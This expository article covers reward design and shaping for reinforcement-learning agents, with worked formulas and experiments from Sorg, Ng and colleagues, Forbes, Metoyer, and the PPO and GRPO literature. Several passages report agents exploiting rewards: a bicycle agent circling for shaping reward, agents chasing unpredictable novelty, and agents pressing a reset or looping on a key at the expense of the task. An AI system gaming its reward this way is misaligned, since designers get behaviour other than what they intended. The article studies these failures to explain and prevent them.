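Q_d(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q_{d−1}(s′, b)], with Q₀ = 0,

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions b. Everything beyond the horizon counts as 0. The longest look-ahead the bird ever needs to find a reward is eight steps. With a smaller d, it sometimes sees no reward at the end of any plan and moves at random, even though it can see the worm.

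Sorg and colleagues let the training reward combine two features, each with its own weight. The first is 1 when the bird has just eaten. The second, a recency feature, is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. It is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. When its weight is positive, the bird goes to places it has not visited lately, so it moves through the corridors systematically until the worm comes within planning range.

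They searched for the best weights separately at each depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird does not plan at all, so no reward can change its random behaviour. From depth 8 onwards the designer's reward already produces the best possible behaviour. At depths 1 to 7, the best reward found improved the score considerably, and in some cases the bird did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the designer's reward. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern elsewhere, with the largest gains for agents of intermediate ability.

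### An agent that cannot remember where it has looked

In the next experiment, the bird can plan any number of steps ahead but sees the worm only when standing on it. The bird treats its current observation as the full state of the world. A better-designed agent would remember which corridors it had checked since its last meal and keep track of where the worm might still be. The table gives the worms eaten per step for this task and two others, Dark Room and Windy.

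| Agent | Hidden worm | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Reference agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each number is an average over 200 runs of 200,000 steps. With the worm hidden, a bird trained on the designer's reward eats fewer than two worms per run, while a bird that moves at random eats about 1,200. According to Sorg, the trained bird tends to get stuck exploring the same location. Its model predicts that food might be there, and its current observation doesn't show that it has just looked. Planning further ahead cannot help, because the plans would rely on the same wrong prediction.

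The best reward found uses the same two features, with a weight of 0.989 on recency and 0.147 on eating. The recency term has to be large enough to outweigh the model's false predictions of nearby food. The bird still cannot predict where the worm is, but it keeps moving between the possible places and eats about 14,900 worms per run. The reference agent, which tracks where the worm could be, eats about 23,000.

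Many methods add a reward for exploration that fades as the agent gains experience, on the assumption that it will eventually know enough. Here the bird has to keep exploring for as long as it lives, because the worm keeps moving and the bird keeps forgetting.

### An agent with a faulty model

In Dark Room, the worm alternates between the top-right and bottom-right corners, and one move in ten goes in a random direction. The bird always sees the worm, but when it is in one of the two dark cells in the middle of the grid, it cannot tell which. Its model therefore mixes up what happens after entering from above with what happens after entering from below, and predicts that the bird will sometimes come out on the opposite side. A bird trained on the designer's reward keeps entering the dark room and coming out on the same side.

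The remedy is a penalty for being in places where the model predicts badly. After each step, the feature computes an error of 1 − p for the outcome that occurred and −p for each outcome that did not, where p is the probability the model gave that outcome. It then takes a moving average of these errors and squares it. If an outcome is random but the model's probability for it is right, the positive and negative errors cancel over time. In the dark room, the errors often do not cancel, because the way out depends on where the bird came in.

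However, a new bird's model is bad everywhere, so this penalty could keep it from learning. Sorg and colleagues add a small bonus, fading with experience, for actions the bird has rarely tried. The best weights they found are 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for prediction error and 0.047 for the bonus. With this reward, the bird takes the long way round and eats more than six times as much as it does with the designer's reward. The reference agent is the best one that avoids the room. Sorg thinks an unbounded agent would probably walk through it, so the upper limit may be higher.

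The thesis compares this to people's fear of snakes, an example from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. People are not good at telling dangerous snakes from harmless ones, and finding out can be fatal. Fearing all snakes is irrational for an expert but makes sense for everyone else.

Windy replaces the dark room with a fan that blows away from the worm. In the fan's cell, 95% of moves fail and push the bird back. The bird's model treats the bird's next position as independent of the worm's, so it cannot represent this wind correctly. The bird tries to force its way through the fan when it learns from the designer's reward. It goes around the fan when it learns from the best reward found, and eats 2.4 times as much as it does with the designer's reward.

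Sorg and colleagues also swapped the rewards between the two tasks. The reward they found in Dark Room scored 0.0782 in Windy, and the Windy reward scored 0.0896 in Dark Room. A version with rounded weights (0.25, −1 and 0.05) did about as well as the separately tuned rewards in both tasks. This suggests that the reward corrects a general weakness of this agent rather than encoding the best route through one particular grid, though the two grids are very similar.

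### A learner with a coarse view of its task

The researchers designed the four foraging tasks themselves, so they took the fifth, Acrobot, from a textbook. Acrobot consists of two simulated rods hanging from a fixed joint, with a motor only at the joint between the rods. The agent has to swing the lower tip past a line one rod's length above the fixed joint. Its score is the number of steps it needs to complete 50 episodes, so lower is better. The designer's reward is −1 per step.

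The agent is a Q-learner that stores values for overlapping ranges of position and speed, with each dimension cut into k bins. Fewer bins let it generalise from less experience but make its estimates cruder. Sorg and colleagues added the height of the tip, on a scale from −1 to 1, as a reward feature. This gives the agent a measure of its progress long before the tip first crosses the line at height 0.5.

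The best reward was approximately the height minus 0.1 at every resolution k. It shortened learning at every resolution except k = 2, where the agent's estimates were too crude to use the height. For many values of k, changing the reward helped more than choosing a better k.

This reward is a strange statement of the goal. It is positive whenever the tip is above 0.1, and the agent does not discount future rewards, so an agent skilled enough to hold the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 would earn more by never finishing. The reward works because this learner does not become that skilled in 50 episodes.

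### When the best reward reverses the designer's preferences

Another experiment in Sorg's thesis shows this conflict. An agent in a 6 × 6 grid can eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or fish, worth 1 each. To catch a fish, it has to pick up a worm, carry it across the grid without eating it, and use it as bait. A Q-learner needs about 12,000 steps to learn to catch fish.

An agent that lives for 12,000 to 25,000 steps has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it, so the best reward strongly encourages eating worms and strongly discourages eating fish, the opposite of what the designer prefers. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward gives a high value to eating fish and penalizes eating worms, so that the agent does not eat its bait. An agent that learns from the designer's reward does not switch to fishing until lifetimes reach about 40,000 steps.

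Adding a constant to every reward changes how a Q-learner explores when its estimates start at zero, so Sorg compared the optimal reward with the designer's reward plus the best constant. The optimal reward still did better for every lifetime he tested, so adding a constant to the designer's reward cannot account for all of its advantage.

An agent that lost reward for eating fish would settle on eating worms forever, even with unlimited time. This reward is misspecified in the sense of the previous section, but it is the best one available for a short-lived learner. A designer who insisted that the training reward always rank outcomes correctly would get a worse agent.

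### How much the experiments establish

The foraging grids have only nine cells, and the researchers built each one to expose a particular limit. They knew what the limit was and chose reward features to suit it, so the search had only two or three weights to find. A designer with a large system may not know what limits it, let alone which feature would help.

The comparison also favors the new reward because that reward, in effect, supplies some of the memory the agent lacks. The hidden-worm agent struggles because it can't remember where it has been, but the recency feature depends on when it last took each action in each state. Sorg acknowledges that a complicated reward could need a lot of memory and that a designer could in principle move all of an agent's computation into its reward. For example, given any policy, a reward of 0 for following it and −1 for doing anything else makes even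 a one-step planner follow it perfectly.

If the designer already knows what good behaviour is, it is therefore almost trivial that some reward makes a bounded agent behave well. The claim is interesting only if fairly simple rewards work without that knowledge. Sorg argues that they can, because a planner adapts by combining the reward with its model of each new environment, while a fixed policy does not adapt. In the 2010 experiments, the best evidence for this is the exchange of rewards between Dark Room and Windy.

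Some theory also covers particular limits on agents. Sorg and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng on agents that lack the resources to plan for what they might learn. Such an agent catches up with an ideal learner in a polynomial number of steps if it receives a bonus that shrinks as it repeats an action in a state. Sorg proves a related guarantee for a bonus based on how uncertain the agent still is about its environment. These results cover only exploration and do not identify the optimal reward.

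Other learners may not need a different reward. For instance, the two policy-gradient algorithms that Booth and colleagues tested did best with the evaluation itself as their reward. This is consistent with the theory, which is only that the designer's reward can be a poor one for some agents, but it is a reason to test that reward before replacing it.

### Paying for the search

The most practical objection to searching for a good reward is the computation it takes. The 2010 experiments simulated agents under many candidate rewards and did not count the computation this used. A designer could have used it for deeper planning instead. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* adds that the exhaustive search used in the first work on the problem does not scale. Sorg's thesis lists the computation required as an open question, though it also offers a gradient method that needs less. Sorg, Singh and Lewis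 describe this method in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*.

Bratman, Singh and colleagues took up this objection in *Strong Mitigation* (2012). They say that a reward achieves weak mitigation if the same agent does better with it than with the designer's reward, however much computation it took to find. Strong mitigation requires that, under the same limit τ on computing time per decision, the best agent that spends part of its time looking for a better reward outscores the best agent that spends all of it planning with the designer's reward.

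Their agents have an actor, which plans and acts, and a critic, which chooses the actor's training reward and judges that reward by the evaluation. Some critics choose from a fixed list of rewards and keep each one for a while, since a reward's effect on behaviour takes time to appear. Others adjust the weights gradually. Both kinds search while the agent is acting, so poor early choices lower its score.

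One experiment compared planning depths from 3 to 11 in a 5 × 3 foraging grid. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, shallower planning with a reward found by search worked better than deeper planning with the designer's reward. With more time, deeper planning with the designer's reward worked better, and at depth 11 it was optimal. A larger grid, with a planner that samples possible futures, had a similar threshold at about 8 milliseconds when the agent was given a correct model of the environment. When the agent had to learn the model, rewards found by search worked better at every time limit tested, partly because they encouraged exploration and so sped up model learning.

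Another experiment used the board game Othello, whose standard board has about 10²⁸ positions. The reward had one weight for each square. At the largest planning settings, searching for a reward nearly doubled the agent's time per move. The agent still played better than conventional agents given equal time, because the rewards it learned let it plan well with fewer and shorter simulated games.

In a taxi experiment by Bratman and colleagues, a critic that chose a different reward for each state did well with a correct model but poorly with a learned one. They suggest that the actor's changing behaviour misled the critic.

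These results resolve the objection about computation but not the one about hand-picked features. In the small foraging grid, the available rewards included the distance to the food, which the conventional planner did not have. The weights for the Othello squares similarly let the agent learn which positions are good. Sorg's thesis includes a fairer comparison, with Othello planners that learn a score for the position at the end of each simulated game fragment but leave the rewards along the way unchanged. Learning the rewards along the way worked better than learning the final score in some settings with fragments of 16 moves, but the advantage disappeared at 32.

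Bratman and colleagues note that even weak mitigation can be worthwhile if the designer finds the reward once and uses it for a long time, because the search then adds little computation per decision. This assumes that the agent and its environment stay roughly the same, since a change in either can change which reward is best.

### Agents without limits

If the agent improves, a reward chosen for its old limits can hold it back. A penalty for entering the dark room helps a bird that gets lost there, but it would deter a better bird that could take the short cut through it.

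Sorg's thesis goes beyond the 2010 conjecture and argues that a different reward cannot help an agent with no limits. The unbounded agent C is the best of all possible rules for choosing actions from past experience. Those rules include any behaviour another reward might produce, so F cannot score higher. This holds even if the designer does not know which of several environments the agent will face, because a random choice among environments at the start can be treated as part of one larger environment.

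The argument assumes a fixed environment, where what happens next depends on what the agent has done and not on which reward it has. The Othello experiments met this assumption by using an opponent that did not adapt. Sorg leaves reward design among several learning agents to future work. If rivals can observe an agent's reward and respond to it, even an unbounded agent may do better with a reward other than the designer's own.

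## Adding guidance without changing the best behaviour

The penalty for eating fish changed which behaviour was best. Designers often want extra reward to speed up learning without changing the best behaviour. Adding reward to guide learning is usually called shaping. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the idea comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who proposed in 1938 to build up complex behaviour in animals from simple acts.

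### Bonuses that an agent can collect forever

Guiding the corridor agent with a bonus for each step to the right can make the best policy one that never reaches the goal, as the earlier bonus for entering state 2 did. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 per step, with no penalty for stepping back. From state 2, finishing returns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85, while moving back and forth between states 2 and 3 forever returns 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63.

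A small enough bonus avoids the problem. With γ = 0.9, finishing stays best as long as the bonus is below about 0.27, so the bonus of 0.01 that helped the two-step planner was safe. With γ = 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.02 because bonuses in the distant future count for more. A designer who picks the bonus without calculating this limit may not notice when a change of discount makes looping better than finishing.

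Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) encountered such a loop in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it could gain reward by riding in circles. In a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

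### Charging for every step back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules out profitable loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for each step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

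Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the route makes no difference. If the agent goes on forever, the discount shrinks γᵀΦ(s_T) to zero. If the episode ends in a terminal state whose potential is zero, that term is zero too. In both cases, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does in between. For any policy, therefore,

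Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ is the value under the shaped reward. All actions in a state lose the same amount and keep their order, so a policy that is optimal under one reward is optimal under the other. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies also survive. A policy whose value is within 0.01 of the best under the shaped reward is within 0.01 of the best under the original one.

The potential of a terminal state must be zero because the sum would otherwise depend on whether and when the agent finishes. Suppose state 4 had a potential of −2. From state 3, finishing would return 1 + 0.9 × (−2) − Φ(3) = −0.8 − Φ(3), while staying in the corridor forever would return −Φ(3), so the agent would do better by never finishing. A time limit can cause the same problem if it ends an episode in a state with a non-zero potential. Without discounting, the proof also requires every policy to reach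 a terminal state eventually.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. The bonus of 0.01 per step right is not potential-based, and it is safe only because of this corridor's goal reward and discount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by working out every change that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. *Reward Shaping* credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

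All of this concerns one learner in a fixed environment. With several learners, shaping would have to preserve equilibria instead.

### The best potential and how to approximate it

The optimal values of the states make an ideal potential. In the corridor, these values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for states 0 to 3, and 0 for the terminal state. The table gives the shaped reward for each step.

| State | Step right | Step left |
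|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.073 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.190 |

A step from state 2 back to state 1, for example, earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, and the last step earns 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that looks one step ahead now always goes right. With the original reward, it would need to look four steps ahead from state 0 to see the goal.

A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate may be enough to guide one. In one test Klassen describes, an agent crossed a square grid and received a reward of −1 on every step. Each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, so the agent made about 0.8 units of progress per step. Ng and colleagues therefore used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential, and also tried half that amount. In a second grid, the agent had to collect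 four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential used the number of flags collected to estimate how much of the journey remained.

### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what shaping does to a Q-learner. Take one learner that receives the shaping reward and another that does not, but whose starting estimates are higher by Φ(s) in every state s. Give both the same experience. The first learner's error on a step is

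r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a),

and the second learner's error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

These are equal, so both learners change their estimates by the same amount, and the estimates still differ by exactly Φ(s) after every step. Because this difference is the same for all actions in a state, it has no effect on an agent that chooses actions by comparing its estimates. Nearly all agents choose this way, including those that sometimes act at random to explore.

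With the optimal values as the potential, the corridor agent starts as if it had already learned how good each state is, but not which way to go. It can step left by mistake at most once in each state, because doing so lowers its estimate for stepping left, and its estimate for stepping right is already correct. Its first episode lasts at most 11 steps, whereas a random walk takes 20 on average. If the goal were in state 100, the first episode would last at most 299 steps, whereas a random walk would take 10,100 on average.

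A poor potential can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that the time a learner takes to first find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its starting estimates are below the true values. The time grows only polynomially if the estimates are above the true values, at least in environments without randomness.

For example, if the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, its values are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. A step left from state 0 leaves the agent in place and earns 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4. If a Q-learner starts with estimates of 0, always takes its highest-rated action and happens to step left first, its estimate for left becomes positive while its estimate for right stays at 0, so it bumps into the wall forever. Without shaping, it would have wandered to the goal. Distance suited the grid of Ng and colleagues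 because each step there gave a reward of −1, so the true values were close to minus the number of steps remaining. In the corridor, the true values lie between 0.729 and 1.

Adding 5 to the potential of every state except the terminal one gets this learner unstuck. The potentials become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, and bumping into the wall now earns −0.1. But an agent that looks only one step ahead will now turn back just before the goal, because in state 3 finishing earns 1 − 4 = −3 and stepping back earns 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3. Both sets of potentials preserve the optimal policy, even though this agent fails with the new set and a learner that explores too little fails with the original one.

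If the agent stores its estimates in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly. Shaping is more useful when there are too many states to list, because a designer cannot easily set a neural network's initial output for each state.

Policy-gradient methods gain less from potential-based shaping. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that shaping leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. The loss weights each action by the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it, and shaping subtracts the state's potential, Φ(s), from that weight, as a baseline does. This reduces noise if the potential is good but adds to it if the potential is bad. With the optimal values as the potential, every action in a straight walk to the goal gets a weight of 0, so the agent learns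 only from episodes that contain a mistake.

### Paying for novelty

For some tasks, nobody knows in advance which states are promising. The standard example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that explores at random almost never scores. For such games, designers often add a bonus for unfamiliar states. The bonus may shrink with the number of earlier visits, or depend on how badly a neural network predicts something about the current screen. Random network distillation, a common method of the second kind, trains one network to imitate the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The bonus is the first network's error, which is large for screens unlike those seen before.

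These bonuses depend on the agent's whole history and do not cancel out along a route, so they can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In the best-known example, an agent stops pursuing its task to watch a television showing random images, because it can never predict the next one. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents trained with random network distillation seek out risky situations, a behaviour researchers call "dancing with skulls".

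Researchers have tried several ways to keep the bonus and restore the optimal policy. One method lets the agent collect bonuses throughout the episode and takes them all back on the last step. To cancel the bonuses exactly, the final penalty has to make up for discounting, so it grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a final penalty of about 23,000. When Forbes and colleagues tried this in Montezuma's Revenge, the agents never scored. Taking back each bonus one step after the agent received it worked better, but not as well as leaving the bonus uncorrected. Another method reduces the bonus to zero by the middle of training. Agents trained this way did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonus ran out, and never recovered.

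Forbes and colleagues propose a method that corrects the bonus only where it would change the agent's preferences. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the game score and the bonus. If an action is worse than the current policy by game score, the method lowers the action's bonus just enough to keep it worse overall. If the action is at least as good by game score, the method raises the bonus where necessary to keep it at least as good overall.

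Suppose the agent expects 10 points from the game and 2 from future bonuses. One action would bring 9 points from the game, an immediate bonus of 3 and 2 from later bonuses, for a total of 14 instead of 12. The method cuts the immediate bonus to slightly less than 1, which brings the total just below 12. It would leave an immediate bonus of 0.5 unchanged, because the total would be only 11.5.

Forbes and colleagues prove that this correction preserves the optimal policies if the value estimates are accurate and training never settles on a policy that a small change would improve. Early estimates are poor, so one version of the method phases the correction in during training. Over 20 runs, this version scored higher than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038). The basic version also scored higher on average, but the difference was not significant. The experiments used a single game, and p = 0.038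 is weak evidence in a study with this many comparisons.

Potentials can also change during training. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2012 proof that the guarantee extends to potentials that depend on time. It still holds because the terms still cancel. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, it remains an open question how fast the guidance can change without destabilising the learner.

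### A safe optimum that the learner misses

Proofs about optimal policies do not cover what a bounded agent will learn. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with a reward modelled on hunger. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small simulated world within 640 steps. Solving the task earns up to 1, and less the longer it takes. The agent also has three needs: to see new views, pick things up, and open or close doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows with time and falls when satisfied. The drive D is the sum of the squared needs, and at each step the agent earns the drop in D.

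The drops in drive cancel as potentials do. Without discounting, they add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. This difference is at most 0.75, and Metoyer proves that the same limit holds with discounting. This is almost potential-based shaping with −D as the potential, but it leaves out the factor γ and does not set the potential to zero when an episode ends, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not apply.

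Metoyer compared returns instead. An episode that fails the task can return at most 0.75. On all 200 layouts he sampled, and at every growth rate he used in training, some route that solved the task returned more. He then added an action that resets all the agent's needs to zero. The best route he then found on each layout used the reset once or twice, still solved the task, and returned at least 1.46.

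He trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Across four settings with 20 runs each, 71 of 80 runs learned the task without the reset action and 2 of 80 learned it with the action. In a second task, all 20 runs learned without the reset action and none of 20 did with it. The table gives the results for one setting of the first task.

| Training reward | Runs that learned the task |
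|---|---|
| Task only | 11 of 20 |
| Task and needs | 20 of 20 |
| Task and needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| Task and needs, each reset costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Task and needs, each reset costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| Task and needs, each reset costs 1 | 20 of 20 |

The needs helped unless the agent could satisfy them with a free reset. Agents with a free reset collected 93 to 96% of the reward available from the needs but hardly any task reward, and their return was less than half that of the best routes that solved the task. The circling bicycle earned a high reward from its loophole, but these agents did not. They also chose among their seven actions almost at random. Nearly all of them had reached the goal early in training, typically within the first 30,000 of two million steps, but few learned from it.

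Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that an agent acting at random already presses the reset about 91 times per episode and so collects most of the 0.75. The frequent small rewards from resetting would then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Whatever the cause, limiting the total reward removed the incentive to give up the task, but the agents still failed at it.

Even without the reset action, when the needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 runs ended with agents that kept dropping the key and picking it up again. At the fastest growth rate, this loop returned −0.94 on average, while the best routes that solved the task returned at least 0.97 on every layout. The loop satisfied one need and left the other two near their maximum. None of the agents in the second task settled into such a loop.

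The study covers two small tasks and essentially one configuration of PPO. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random action, though it could matter a great deal for agents that ended up acting almost at random. He computed the returns of the solving routes after the experiments, assuming that the agent sees the whole world, but the trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 area. He recorded his 23 hypotheses in advance, and nine failed, including the hypothesis that a reset cost of 0.1 would be too low to restore the task.

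He did vary whether PPO rescales its weights within each batch of experience. From the task reward alone, 11 of 20 runs learned the task with rescaling, and none did without it. Rescaling also made the key-dropping loop possible. In one comparison with the same reward, 27 of 60 runs fell into the loop with rescaling, and none of 60 did without it.

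## How the loss and its settings decide what a reward teaches

Metoyer's agents learned only when PPO rescaled the weights in its loss, even though the task reward stayed the same. A search can find an entire loss function, but people usually write one by hand and then choose its settings, such as a discount factor, a baseline or a limit on the size of each update. Some settings affect only how fast an agent learns, while others affect which behaviour it learns.

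### A shorter horizon when data are scarce

The discount factor used in evaluation expresses how much the designer cares about later results, but training can use a different one. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that when an evaluation gives later results a lot of weight, an agent with little data can score better by planning with a smaller discount factor than the evaluation uses.

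The agent estimates the probability of each next state by counting past transitions, then computes the best policy for that estimated model. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever or to one that gives none. If the agent has tried the action twice and reached the good state both times, it estimates that the action always leads there. With γ = 0.99, the good state is worth 100, so the agent overestimates the action's value by 49.5. With γ = 0.5, the good state is worth 2, and the overestimate is only 0.5. A smaller γ makes the agent rely more on immediate rewards, which it estimates more accurately.

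Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the agent's policy can fall short of the best one, for an agent that knows the rewards but has to estimate the transitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

(γ_eval − γ) R_max / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n].

Here γ_eval is the evaluation's discount, γ the training discount, R_max the largest reward, n the number of samples for each state and action, and |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions. |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal in at least one environment with this reward and training discount. The left-hand term is the error from short-sightedness, which disappears when γ = γ_eval. The right-hand term is the error from an inaccurate model, which shrinks with more data but grows with γ.

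With R_max = 1 and γ_eval = 0.99, short-sightedness lowers the value by at most 99 for γ = 0 and 90 for γ = 0.9. The factor in front of the square root is 2 for γ = 0, 200 for γ = 0.9 and 20,000 for γ = 0.99. No policy can fall short by more than 100 in this case, so these limits are far too loose for choosing a discount, but they show why the best discount rises as data accumulate.

The number of candidate policies, |Π|, also grows with the discount factor γ. If γ = 0 and no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward, only one policy can be optimal. With two actions and γ close to 1, at least a quarter of all policies can be optimal. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in other kinds of machine learning, where a richer set of models fits the training data better but may do worse on new data.

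They tested the idea in 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, using an evaluation discount of 0.99 and between 5 and 50 recorded walks of ten steps each. The best training discount rose with the amount of data but on average stayed below about 0.65. A designer cannot normally test each discount in the true environment, so they also tried cross-validation, learning a policy from part of the data and evaluating it on the rest. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount for every amount of data.

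Every action in these environments gives some immediate reward, which favours short horizons. If an agent's only reward is far away, as in the corridor, heavy discounting leaves it with a much weaker signal to guide it. Sorg's bird, which could see the worm and had a good model, benefited from planning up to eight steps ahead. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study how much performance an agent loses by planning over a short horizon when its model is accurate.

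### Baselines, clipping and entropy bonuses

A designer can subtract a baseline from the weights in a policy-gradient loss, but the baseline must not depend on the action. Suppose an agent chooses left or right with equal probability and receives 10 for left and 11 for right. Without a baseline, each sample of left makes left more probable, because 10 is positive. The policy shifts towards right only over many samples, because 11 is slightly larger than 10. With a baseline of 10.5, left has a weight of −0.5 and right has a weight of 0.5, so a sample of either action moves the policy towards right by the same amount.

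Subtracting a baseline B doesn't change the average update. It subtracts B × Σ π(a) ∇log π(a), which equals B × ∇Σ π(a), and this is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The remaining weight estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average.

Clipping addresses the problem that the loss has the right gradient only for the policy that collected the data. PPO lets an agent take several steps on one batch. For each action it computes the ratio ρ of the new probability to the old one, and it maximises

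min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A],

where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an action with probability 0.5 and a positive advantage no longer affects the gradient once its probability exceeds 0.6. If its advantage is negative, it drops out below 0.4. In the earlier corridor example with a reward of −1 per step, a single lucky walk would have driven the probability of stepping right towards zero, but clipping removes the incentive to go below 0.4. The limits are relative, so an action with probability 0.01 can reach only 0.012 before it drops out.

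An entropy bonus rewards the policy for staying random. Entropy is −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. The designer multiplies it by a coefficient β and adds it to the quantity the agent maximises. Unlike a baseline, this changes the best policy. In a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the action's reward. With β = 0.5, the agent takes the worse action 12% of the time, no matter how long it trains.

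In theory, entropy bonuses also help when the gradient is nearly zero. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, note that the bonuses often don't noticeably help language models, which have too many possible outputs. Entropy is also an unreliable measure of progress. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared two runs with different batch sizes. Entropy fell almost identically in both, but the run with larger batches did much better on separate tests.

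### One update from eight answers

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming questions, where a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. PPO normally needs an additional network to estimate the baseline, which is expensive when the policy is already a large language model. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, instead has the model answer each question several times and uses the average reward of the group as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

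A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose one answer in eight is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.125 / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. Every token (a word or piece of a word) receives the advantage of the answer it belongs to. The update therefore makes all the tokens of the correct answer more probable, including those in any mistaken steps.

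| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | The same without dividing by the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 and −0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 and −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a question the model answers correctly 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups. A variant called DAPO discards such groups and samples more questions until the batch is full. It also raises PPO's upper clipping limit, typically from 0.2 to 0.28, so that improbable tokens can gain more probability in one update.

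### What the two divisions do

GRPO also divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length in tokens. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that dividing by length and dividing by the standard deviation both bias learning.

Dividing an advantage of −0.38 by answer length gives each token a weight of −0.0038 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.00038 in one of 1,000 tokens. Long wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token, and the model drifts towards them. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with GRPO, wrote longer and longer answers during training, and many people took this as a sign of improving reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the length bias may account for some of the growth. They found the same division in five popular open-source implementations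 of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, but evenly split questions still get more weight in total. When only one answer in a group of eight is correct, that answer has a larger advantage than any answer in an evenly split group, but the other seven have small ones. Ignoring signs, the advantages add up to 5.3 with one correct answer and 8 with four. Without the division, the sums are 1.75 and 4, so the division narrows the relative gap. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, overstates this effect when it says that the formula strongly emphasizes nearly decided questions and gives little emphasis to contested ones.

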